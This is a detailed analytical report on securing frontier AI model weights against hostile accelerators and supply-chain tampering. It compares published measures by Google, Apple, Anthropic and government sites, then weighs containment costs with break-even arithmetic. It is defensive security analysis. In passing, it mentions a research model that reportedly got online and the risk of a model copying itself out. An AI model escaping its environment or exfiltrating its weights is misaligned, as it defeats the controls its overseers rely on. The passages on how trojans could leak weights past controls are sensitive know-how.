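Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 applies its strictest measures to models that could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Meta would stop developing such a model, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect it against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights Meta publishes, but sabotage through a compromised chip still would be. The framework doesn't require evidence that the chips can be trusted.

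### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's policy contains the most relevant rules for outside review, but they are not designed to uncover a hardware problem. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' risks and its safeguards, including security. It must track and report any noteworthy departure from the practices a report describes, so a disclosed measure is somewhat more binding than an ordinary statement on a company's website.

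Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would consider important. In other cases, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review, which may stay private. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and has 30 days to comment. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but they don't need hardware expertise. They judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, and no one has to open a server or inspect a chip. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

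A developer may well do more than it publishes. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and a company that checked its chips would have good reason not to reveal which tests it used. Contracts with chip makers are usually confidential, and any help from an intelligence agency might be classified.

An invented example shows how little silence can prove. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a given developer has a serious program for detecting altered accelerators, and that a developer with such a program would mention it publicly 30 percent of the time. If the developer has said nothing, the chance that it has a program falls only to

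(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent.

Companies' admissions are better evidence. Anthropic has acknowledged that its isolated network is a prototype without matching physical security, and that its ASL-3 standard does not cover attackers who work for states. A company that had secretly built a complete SL5 facility would have little reason to disclose either limitation.

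## What cloud companies and air-gapped sites are known to run

Frontier developers rent most of their accelerators, so the cloud companies that own them could be taking precautions that the developers don't mention. Governments also run AI models in buildings that already keep out foreign spies. Either group could have built a cluster on the assumption that its accelerators are compromised.

### What would count

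Such a cluster would have at least one defense that still works if the accelerator is hostile, such as isolation, a cap on outgoing data, or a check of its results on independent chips. The builder would have adopted that defense because the accelerator might be hostile. An operator who isolates a network to stop hackers also gets some protection against a hostile chip, but may overlook routes that mainly such a chip would use, such as power readings or the return of failed accelerators to their maker. The cluster would also have to be large enough to train a frontier model, since a few servers used only for inference are much easier to seal.

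### Google's sealed clusters

The closest match in size is GKE Hypercluster, a Google Cloud service for AI work. InfoQ (2026) reported that one control system can manage a million chips on 256,000 machines in several regions. Google designed the service with Anthropic and offers it only to selected customers, according to the program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Anthropic has therefore been pursuing confidential computing, even though it didn't choose the technology as one of its "moonshot" projects in April.

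In an ordinary cluster, every machine runs management software, and administrators can log in to fix problems. Hypercluster moves most of that software to separate control machines. A customer can then seal the machines that handle the weights. Google Cloud describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The customer encrypts the weights with a key from a hardware security module and stores the encrypted file in Google's cloud.
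2. A sealed machine starts a minimal operating system that gives administrators no way to log in and runs only programs that the customer has approved.
3. The machine sends measurements of its firmware and programs to Google's attestation service, which returns a verifiable result.
4. A machine that passes gets access to the encrypted file and the key.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment. GPUs use NVIDIA's confidential computing, and TPUs use Google's own Titanium Intelligence Enclave.

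Google says it aims to keep weights and customer queries hidden from the customer's administrators and from Google's own staff. A hostile accelerator defeats the scheme at the last step because it receives the weights in readable form. Google's overview doesn't mention a cap on outgoing data. One pool of machines can also span several regions, whereas the SL5 Standard confines each Weight Enclave to a single facility.

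Google Cloud promises in a conference listing, *GKE hypercluster*, that weights will be "cryptographically invisible to cloud providers and platform admins alike". That fairly describes what Google's employees could see. But Google also designs the TPU and runs both the attestation service and the key store, so a customer who suspected Google's hardware would be relying on Google to check it.

In an earlier listing for the same session, *GKE supercluster*, Google Cloud offered to teach customers how to "secure and train" their models, so Google apparently intends the design for training as well. Neither company seems to have announced which Claude models run on sealed machines, or whether Anthropic has trained any on them.

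Google uses the same TPU enclave in Private AI Compute, a service that handles AI requests from consumers. Google says it has hardened these machines against physical theft of data. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service, including the access lists that govern its outgoing data, but noted that its coverage of several components was limited. An access list restricts where data may go but not how much, so a trojan could hide weights in traffic to an approved destination.

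Microsoft is working on something closer to containment. At the June summit, its researcher Antoine Delignat-Lavaud was due to present a "virtual data diode" that would let a customer control all data moving into and out of its cloud account. Unlike RAND's physical diodes, Microsoft's version extends confidential computing, so it presumably depends on the chips that enforce it. If those chips were trustworthy host processors, the diode could still restrain a malicious accelerator.

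In the abstract for his talk at the summit, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, writes that he expects AI to let defenders remove security bugs before software ships, an advantage that would reverse "overnight" if the weights of such a model leaked. He gives confidential computing a central role, calling it "the control that protects the control." If he is right, his argument also depends on trustworthy accelerators.

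### Designing a chip and making it

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own accelerators (TPU, Trainium and Maia, respectively). This lets them inspect the whole circuit description, vet the engineers and leave out functions they don't need. However, none of them owns a factory that could make its accelerators.

In Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, Google writes that it distrusts every connector, circuit board and cable in a server. It treats the inside of the chip package as the protected area. Its list of threats includes firmware that a compromised manufacturer has infected, devices that a technician secretly plugs in, and memory modules that a thief freezes and carries away to read. The list doesn't include altered circuitry inside a processor.

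Google comes close to describing containment in one passage, where it says that if an attacker corrupts a chip's behavior in a running system, the architecture should identify and isolate that chip. If that fails, Google says, the attacker would still have to get past further barriers to reach other machines. This could work well against a single bad chip. But a trojan from the design team or the foundry could be in every chip of the same type, and isolating all of them would mean shutting down the cluster. The barriers also do little to protect the weights, which are already on the accelerator.

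Google's most careful supply-chain work concerns Titan, a small security chip that checks a server's firmware before the server starts. Coleman's panel rated the configuration of finished chips as having a high risk of tampering, and Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains how the company protects this stage. At a contractor's assembly and test plant, chips enter a room with four cameras and no people. A machine connects each new chip to a "Scribe", an epoxy-encased Titan chip that supplies the setup program. The new chip generates a secret with its own random number generator, burns it into its fuses and outputs only a matching public key. The Scribe signs a record of that key for Google's database. A stolen Scribe loses its signing key when it loses power.

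This procedure makes it hard for the plant's staff to copy a chip's identity or register a counterfeit, but it assumes that the foundry fabricated the circuit as designed. A foundry that had rigged the random number generator could predict the secret in every chip, and the Scribe would still register the chips as genuine. Google doesn't mention inspecting the finished circuitry in its description of the process.

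Google Cloud writes that it vets outside component vendors and works with them to "audit and validate the security properties" of the components. It gives no details, so it's unclear whether anyone examines the circuits. Google is more specific about old encrypted storage drives, which it wipes and verifies twice before they leave its custody. It shreds on site any that fail. Applying the same rule to failed accelerators would stop a trojan from carrying weights back to the manufacturer, but Google states the rule only for storage devices.

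### Apple's inspections

Apple has said more than Google about how it deals with servers that may have been tampered with. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, assumes an attacker who can reach servers in the supply chain, defeat some of their hardware protections and perhaps read data as a server processes it. Apple wants to protect its users' requests, not the model's weights, from this attacker.

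During manufacturing, Apple takes an inventory of each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects if the server is opened. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again, using data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's key only after this check, and an iPhone does not send data to a server that lacks a certificate.

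These checks are good at catching an added component, a swapped part or a server opened in transit. Apple doesn't claim that its images show the circuitry inside the processor, which Apple designs and an outside foundry makes. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Apple had begun shipping servers for the system from a new plant in Houston. The plant puts assembly in the United States but doesn't change who fabricates the chips.

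| Stage | Google's published measures | Apple's published measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Own TPUs and security chips, some based on open-source designs | Own processors |
| Fabrication | No check of finished circuits described | No check of finished circuits described |
| Chip identity | Automated setup in a room without people | A certificate for a key tied to each server's processor |
| Server assembly | Own circuit boards with few connectors | Inventory, imaging, seal and tamper switch |
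| Arrival | Attestation before a server may do any work | Repeat checks and an outside observer |

Both companies concentrate on the stages before and after the foundry, which may be sensible because Coleman's panel considered a modern chip factory one of the hardest places to tamper unnoticed. But the panel also rated packaging as high-risk, and neither company describes a check that would detect a change made inside an accelerator's package.

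In addition to inspection, Apple limits what one compromised server can do, because it expects that a small, sophisticated attack might escape notice. It calls this method target diffusion. The iPhone leaves identifying details out of the part of the request used for routing, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The system that distributes requests therefore doesn't know whose request it is handling when it selects a group of servers, and the phone encrypts the request only for that group. An attacker who controls a few servers can't steer a particular person's requests to them.

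If a share f of the servers is compromised and the phone encrypts a request for k of them, the chance that at least one compromised server could decrypt it is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In an invented example with one compromised server in a thousand and groups of 20, that chance is about 2 percent. This method does provide containment, and Apple adopted it because the hardware might be compromised. It fails if every processor has the same trojan, because f is then 1 and so is P. It also doesn't transfer to model weights, because every server, or small group of servers, needs a complete copy of the model, and a thief may need to compromise only one.

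### Two vendors to vouch for the software

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to rented machines in Google's cloud, which have Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chips. Google Cloud identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and nobody can alter earlier entries without detection. If a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation of its software must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple says it took both measures because of the risk of supply-chain attacks.

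InfoQ (2026) concluded that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain of verification. That seems right if the two roots are independent, and it resembles the Rule of Two that the SL5 Standard applies to encryptors. But the rule governs who attests to the software, and a trojan in the GPU can read everything the GPU processes without changing the software or its attestation.

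Apple also says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and it regularly restarts the shared software that runs the model. These precautions would slow an attacker who had broken in through software. The service runs only finished models. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

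### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Government sites offer much stronger isolation. In early 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. By August, the machine had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

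The whole supercomputer sits on that network, so a hostile accelerator would have no ordinary way to send the weights to its maker. In practice, this may contain the chip better than anything the cloud companies offer.

The accelerators are NVIDIA GH200s, a commercial product that combines a CPU and a GPU. There is no public sign that NVIDIA made a special version for the laboratory or that anyone examined the circuitry. Venado was in use before it moved to the classified network, so the laboratory must have accepted hardware that had operated under looser rules. Any checks it made then aren't public.

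OpenAI and the laboratory don't seem to have explained in their announcements how the weights got in. Somebody presumably carried them in on approved media or sent them through a controlled one-way link. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept any control over the copy once it was inside.

The laboratory needed a classified network because its scientists work with nuclear secrets. Protecting the weights was not the main reason for the isolation, since OpenAI had already released o3 to paying customers and the copies on commercial servers would have been easier targets for a spy. NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, likewise described the purpose as speeding up national security research. All the announced work is inference, and nothing indicates that OpenAI trained a model there.

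### Classified clouds

Other isolated sites have since opened or are planned. In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud for secret nuclear data with Amazon Web Services (AWS) (NNSA, 2026). The same day, AWS announced a Secret Cloud for companies that do classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Both are general computing services, and their launch doesn't show which frontier models they hold, if any.

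CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud for US intelligence and defense agencies, according to a July announcement. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that it will operate in data centers accredited as SCIFs. These are secure rooms whose rules the SL5 Standard adapts, and their accreditation covers the premises but not the processors inside.

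Some training takes place behind an air gap. Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, now offers US agencies a system for running NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated networks. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Nemotron is an open model that anyone can download, so only what the agency adds is secret. Adapting a finished model also takes far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch.

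In all these cases, the government had good reasons for isolation that were unrelated to the accelerator. The operators may well have planned for a hostile chip too, since they know a great deal about foreign intelligence services, but they don't publish their threat models.

### Why several kinds of chip are not a defense

Anthropic's deals for different kinds of accelerators are about capacity rather than protection against hostile chips. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reports that Anthropic will have access to up to a million Google TPUs, alongside its large supply of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic divides its work among the chips, and nothing public suggests that it routinely uses one kind to check another's results.

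The variety becomes a defense only if the developer compares results across chips, and a shared foundry weakens even that comparison. Suppose that each design team has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and each foundry a 2 percent chance, all independently. If two chips come from different foundries, the chance that both are compromised is

(1 − 0.95 × 0.98)² ≈ 0.5 percent.

If they come from the same foundry, and a compromised foundry would alter both, it is

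0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 2.2 percent.

With these invented numbers, sharing a foundry makes a joint failure more than four times as likely. A developer whose four kinds of chip come mostly from TSMC would gain more from a checker made elsewhere than from a fifth TSMC-made design.

### No known example

No public evidence shows that anyone runs a training-scale cluster designed on the assumption that its accelerators may be hostile. Apple's reasoning comes closest, but its system only runs finished models and protects users' data. Hypercluster is large enough, but its design treats the accelerator as trusted. The government sites are isolated to protect other secrets.

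Specialists are unlikely to have missed a public description of such a cluster. The program for NIST's July 2026 workshop of researchers and officials included talks on SL5, RAND's SL3 standard and protection against hostile states. Judging by the titles NIST listed, the speakers on high security presented standards and frameworks, and none reported on a working cluster of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the same month, still treats RAND's tamper-resistant module for model weights as something to develop. It adds that existing trusted execution environments "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries".

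It is less certain that no such cluster exists at all. A company can't easily hide a data center that uses as much power as a city, but it can hide the device that limits the building's outgoing data, or its reason for installing one. The conclusion is also firmer for Apple and Google than for Amazon and Microsoft, because Apple and Google have explained their threat models in some detail.

The most likely exception is a classified site that only runs finished models. An intelligence agency may know of real cases of chip tampering that it can't disclose, and it already has the buildings and cleared staff and routinely reviews everything that leaves. It could also secretly cap outgoing data and forbid returning failed chips. A secret site for training frontier models is less plausible, because it would need a very large share of the world's newest accelerators, and their makers and investors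 would probably notice where they had gone.

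## What the defenses cost and when they would pay

No training cluster appears to be designed to withstand compromised accelerators. This may be negligence, or it may be a sensible decision not to spend billions on an unlikely threat. Deciding which requires comparing the cost of the defenses with the harm they would probably prevent.

### The break-even rule

A defense pays for itself if

C < L × Δp

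where C is its extra cost, L the loss it guards against, and Δp the amount by which it lowers the chance of that loss. All three should cover the same period, such as the working life of a cluster. The smallest reduction that justifies the cost is therefore C / L.

Suppose a cluster costs $50 billion and a theft would do $100 billion of damage. The damage figure is invented, and no good estimate of it exists. A defense that adds 5 percent to the price of the cluster costs $2.5 billion. To be worth its cost, it must lower the chance of theft by at least 2.5 percentage points, or one point for every billion dollars spent.

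A complete second cluster, using another maker's chips to check every result, would cost $50 billion. To break even, it would have to lower the probability of the loss by 50 percentage points, which is possible only if hostile chips had at least a 50 percent chance of causing the loss to begin with. Rechecking a random 1 percent of the work on independent chips would cost roughly $0.5 billion and would break even with a reduction of half a percentage point.

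The rule treats a guaranteed cost of $1 billion as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion. A government might reasonably pay more than $1 billion to remove that risk if it could never reverse the loss.

### Buildings, racks and boundary devices

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost more than $100 billion when complete. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, puts sites with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At these costs, the $50 billion cluster in the example would have a little over a gigawatt of servers.

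The SL5 Standard models its buildings on SCIFs, the government's secure rooms for classified work. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost of building one at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives similar figures, around $500 for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen, and some need security clearances, which limits the choice of contractors.

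If the cluster needed two million square feet of such space, the space would cost between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, including some walls and floors that any data center needs. This estimate is rough, and the true cost could be higher or lower, because the prices come mostly from rooms where people work. A hall that has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat needs large pipes and ducts, each of which makes a hole in the shielding.

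Thiergart and colleagues don't give a price for the shielded racks they require. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the example cluster would have nearly 9,000 racks. If each enclosure cost $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, shielding them all would cost about $0.9 billion. The device that limits outgoing data would be much cheaper, because a site needs only a few. Even $100 million spent on designing a special chip for it would be 0.2 percent of the cluster's price.

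### Encryption

Researchers have measured the performance lost to encryption more carefully than the defenses' other drawbacks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, compares the same work on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with its protections on and off. With them on, well-configured inference lost 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, but unmodified software lost 30 to 40 percent. Training lost 10 to 13 percent.

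Part of the slowdown comes from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Encryption raises the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, and in one test the system needed about 181 commands for every step of text generation. When the CPU sent them one by one, each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded the sequence once and replayed it as a single command, each step took 1.04 times as long.

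The rest comes from encrypting the data that GPUs send each other, and better software can reduce this only by making them exchange less. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire loss in training to this traffic. They tested a single machine, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands, and they didn't measure the slowdown from protecting data sent between machines. Confidential.ai presumably also has an interest in low figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested the older H100 and found a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected inference, although the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

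Confidential mode also disables much of the NVIDIA tool that engineers use to find where a program wastes time, a drawback these percentages don't include. The tool is restricted because its measurements could leak secrets.

A tenth of the cluster's training capacity is worth $5 billion at the purchase price. Giving up that capacity for encryption would not protect against a hostile accelerator, so the encryption is justified only if stopping hackers, dishonest administrators and people who tap cables is worth that much.

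### Inspection

Chip inspection might not be worth the money even if it is cheap. The example cluster would have over 600,000 accelerators. If X-raying each one cost $100, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be a little over $60 million. Taking apart a sample of 300 chips worth $40,000 each would destroy $12 million of hardware, and the laboratory work would cost extra. The SL5 Standard calls for inspections but doesn't give a budget for them.

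But Δp may be close to zero. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, photographed the circuitry of four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. They found 37 of the 40 differences that colleagues had planted. The three they missed were all in the newest chip, made on a 28 nm process. The result is encouraging for a boundary device made in an older factory, but leading accelerators have much finer circuits, and their buyers rarely have the design files.

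### Slower research

The restrictions on researchers may well be a bigger drawback than the expense of the buildings. Isolation forces them to wait for approvals, carry data on physical media and do without familiar software. The Institute for Security and Technology includes keeping labs productive in the goal, but no developer or standards group seems to have published an estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. Anthropic has been measuring the effect in its prototype environments, and it would be very useful if it released the results.

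The cost of idle machines, at least, can be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the example cluster would cost nearly $10 billion a year, or about $26 million a day. The cost depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. A one-gigawatt data center would cost about $13 billion a year if its chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

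If security rules wasted a tenth of the cluster's time, the loss would be about $1 billion a year, not counting staff time or ground lost to competitors. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the value of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. A security team that wanted to stop the cluster for three days to examine odd traffic would have to justify a cost of nearly $80 million.

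| Defense or burden | Cost for the $50 billion cluster | Reduction needed for a $100 billion loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that caps outgoing data | $0.1 billion | 0.1 points | Invented price |
| Confidential computing, inference only | $0.5–1.5 billion | 0.5–1.5 points | Measured on one machine |
| Secure buildings | $0.7–2 billion | 0.7–2 points | Published prices, assumed floor area |
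| Shielded racks | $0.9 billion | 0.9 points | Invented price |
| A tenth of the cluster's time, for five years | $5 billion | 5 points | Modeled yearly cost, invented loss of time |
| Confidential computing, training only | $5–6.5 billion | 5–6.5 points | Measured on one machine |
| Duplicate cluster | $50 billion | 50 points | Price of the cluster |

### How likely tampering is

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how likely an AI accelerator is to arrive with a trojan in it. The evidence consists of experiments, one well-documented practice and several accusations.

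The experiments show that a trojan can be tiny. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built one called A2 into a working processor, using a small capacitor that collected a little charge each time a neighboring wire switched. An unusual sequence of instructions made the wire switch often enough to fill the capacitor, which then gave the attacker's program full control of the machine. During normal use the charge leaked away, so ordinary tests would almost never trigger the trojan. A2 and trojans such as the one that leaked weights over Wi-Fi establish that somebody in a foundry or design team could insert a trojan, but not that anyone has inserted one in a commercial chip. A modern accelerator is also much harder to alter than a simple research processor.

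States do tamper with equipment on its way to customers. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document describing how the agency intercepted shipments of routers and servers, installed hidden devices that reported back to it, and sent the packages on. It included photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. This is strong evidence that states are willing and able to tamper with shipments, but the agency altered finished equipment for chosen targets, and the document doesn't describe changes to a processor's circuitry. Careful inspection on arrival, like Apple's, has a reasonable chance of finding such added devices. The Crypto AG affair shows that intelligence services will also corrupt a manufacturer for decades, although that company made cipher machines and the services owned it.

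The best-known accusation that China tampered with hardware remains unproven. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The report is therefore very weak evidence of such tampering. Even if it is true, it describes an extra part on a circuit board, which an X-ray can reveal.

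On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying NVIDIA had mature technology to track its chips and switch them off remotely. The regulator also referred to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. A bill introduced that May would have required high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling.

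NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or "kill switches" and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any such feature would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993 and in which researchers found serious flaws. CPO Magazine noted at the time of the denial that no public evidence supported the Chinese claims, and none seems to have appeared since.

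The episode shows that a government can distrust a foreign accelerator without proof, and that it may have commercial and diplomatic reasons to say so. It came about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, while China was promoting its own chips. NVIDIA's denial is weak evidence, because a dishonest company would issue one too. The argument about hackers is a good reason for NVIDIA not to add a backdoor deliberately, but it doesn't apply to a spy on the design team working without the company's knowledge. NVIDIA also says security should rest on "independent validation". A published check of the circuitry by outside engineers would be better evidence than a denial.

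Someone who puts the chance of a successful theft through altered accelerators at 0.1 percent over the cluster's life can justify spending at most $100 million against that threat alone, while an estimate of 5 percent would justify up to $5 billion. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, since few buyers could detect a trojan and an intelligence service that found one might keep quiet.

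The potential gain to a state is a reason not to set the estimated chance of an attempted theft too low. If stolen weights were worth $100 billion to a state, an operation that cost $1 billion, the full budget of RAND's strongest attacker, would break even with a 1 percent chance of success. Containment can deter such an attacker only by making success very unlikely or by delaying the theft until the model is out of date.

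### Why containment is easier to justify

A defense that works against several threats can add up its benefits:

C < L₁Δp₁ + L₂Δp₂ + L₃Δp₃

Suppose that isolation, shielding and a cap on outgoing data together cost $2.5 billion, and that they lower the chance of theft by 1.2 percentage points for hackers and 1 point for employees. At $100 billion per theft, these reductions are worth $2.2 billion. To cover the remaining $0.3 billion, the defenses need to lower the chance of theft through a hostile accelerator by only 0.3 points. The risk that a model might try to copy itself out would be a further reason for the same spending.

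Supply-chain assurance for the accelerator has fewer other benefits. A vetted factory doesn't protect against a bribed administrator or a flaw in the operating system. It protects against counterfeits and deliberate weaknesses, and may secure the supply of chips, but the threat of tampering would have to justify most of the cost. No accredited plant can currently make a leading accelerator, so the cost would also include bringing a new manufacturing process, memory and packaging under the same protection.

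Good containment also makes assurance less valuable. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the accelerators are hostile, and half of such attacks would succeed in an ordinary data center, so the chance of theft by this route is 2 percent. Stricter vetting that halved the chance of a hostile chip would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point, worth $1 billion. If containment had cut the attacks' success rate to 5 percent, the chance of theft would be only 0.2 percent, and the same vetting would lower it by a tenth of a point, worth $100 million.

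A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a trojan from sabotaging a training run, so it doesn't make vetting chips any less valuable against sabotage. A developer that feared sabotage more than theft should spend relatively more on vetting chips and on checking results with independent chips.

### Why not close the cheaper routes first?

A state that wants a developer's weights has many easier ways to get them than altering a chip. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints RAND's list of these methods, which includes exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, extortion and getting an agent hired. While such routes remain open, a defense against hardware trojans seems to add little security.

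The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the easier routes together have an 80 percent chance of success and a chip trojan has an independent 2 percent chance. The total chance of success is 80.4 percent, so closing the chip route lowers it by only 0.4 points. Once better security has cut the easier routes to 10 percent, the total is 11.8 percent, and closing the chip route lowers it by 1.8 points, four and a half times as much.

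However, a developer can't wait until everything else is done to start on chips. Security features in an accelerator take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues write that a lab can't add measures with long lead times once the need becomes urgent. Buildings are also hard to retrofit. Under new US rules for SCIFs, radio shielding must be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, expects that many existing rooms will need a complete rebuild. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of IAPS argue that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it to a finished data center.

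Attackers need lead time too. A state that wanted a trojan in the accelerators of 2029 would have to reach the design team or the factory well before then, possibly while bribery was still easy. It might do so because it expected the easier routes to close.

This reply justifies early spending only on work that has to start early, such as shielded walls, space for boundary devices and contracts with chip designers. It doesn't justify delaying software updates or staff vetting to pay for that work. The objection is much stronger against foundry assurance than against containment, because limiting outgoing data also makes several of the cheaper attack routes harder.

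### Would any lab accept such isolation?

Security specialists who work with demanding customers often see them ask for the highest level of protection, refuse it when they hear what it requires, and then adopt something much weaker under the same name. This could easily happen with SL5, because researchers would have to give up the internet and most of their usual software. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that RAND wants software at this level to come only from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, whereas researchers at a frontier lab use an enormous number of outside programs.

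Anthropic's doubts and delays over isolated networks partly support the objection. But OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, after one of its research models got online. This measure is far short of SL5, but it suggests a serious incident can make a developer accept restrictions it might have rejected a few months earlier.

Supporters of SL5 answer that labs don't need to accept the full restrictions now. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to switch within six months of deciding to, and Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress. An invented example shows why waiting can be worth money. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that models become so important that a theft would cost $100 billion, and that a theft would otherwise do little harm. Building and running everything from the start costs $2.5 billion, so it needs a reduction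 of

2.5 / (0.3 × 100) ≈ 8.3 percentage points

in the cases where the models do become important. If the developer spends $0.5 billion on preparation and the other $2 billion only when necessary, the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = $1.1 billion. The reduction needed falls to about 3.7 points.

The option has value only if the developer uses it in time. Six months is a long time when some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Pressure from competitors would also be greatest when the lab has to switch, because a lab whose model speeds up its research would lose the most by slowing down. Isolating a cluster can't recover weights that have already been stolen. A lab that means to use the option would do well to decide in advance which capability triggers the switch, and to rehearse it on a real project. Otherwise the preparation could become the weaker substitute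 that the skeptics predict.

### The developer's loss and the public's

The result depends heavily on whose losses the formula counts. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access to the model. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich value the investment in a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. If $500 million were the whole loss, a defense costing $2.5 billion would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain. The case for SL5 therefore rests on the harm a rival state could do with the model, most of which would fall on people other than the developer.

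Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion in lost business and the country $100 billion, including the developer's loss. To break even on the $2.5 billion defense, the developer needs it to cut the probability of theft by 25 percentage points, while the country needs a cut of only 2.5 points. If the actual cut falls between those figures, the defense is worth its price to the country but loses the developer money.

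Hardware trojans widen this gap, because a backdoor that a foreign state saves for a war doesn't reduce the company's peacetime profits. Competition also widens it, because the first developer to accept a 5 percent overhead puts itself at a disadvantage.

Requiring all leading developers to build the defenses would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law. A government could also pay part of the cost. If the $2.5 billion defense lowered the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, it would be worth $0.5 billion to the developer and $5 billion to the country. A $2 billion subsidy would then be enough to make the developer willing to build it, and the country would still gain $2.5 billion overall. The government would want evidence that the developer had built what it promised. An inspector could test a shielded room or a cap on outgoing data on site.
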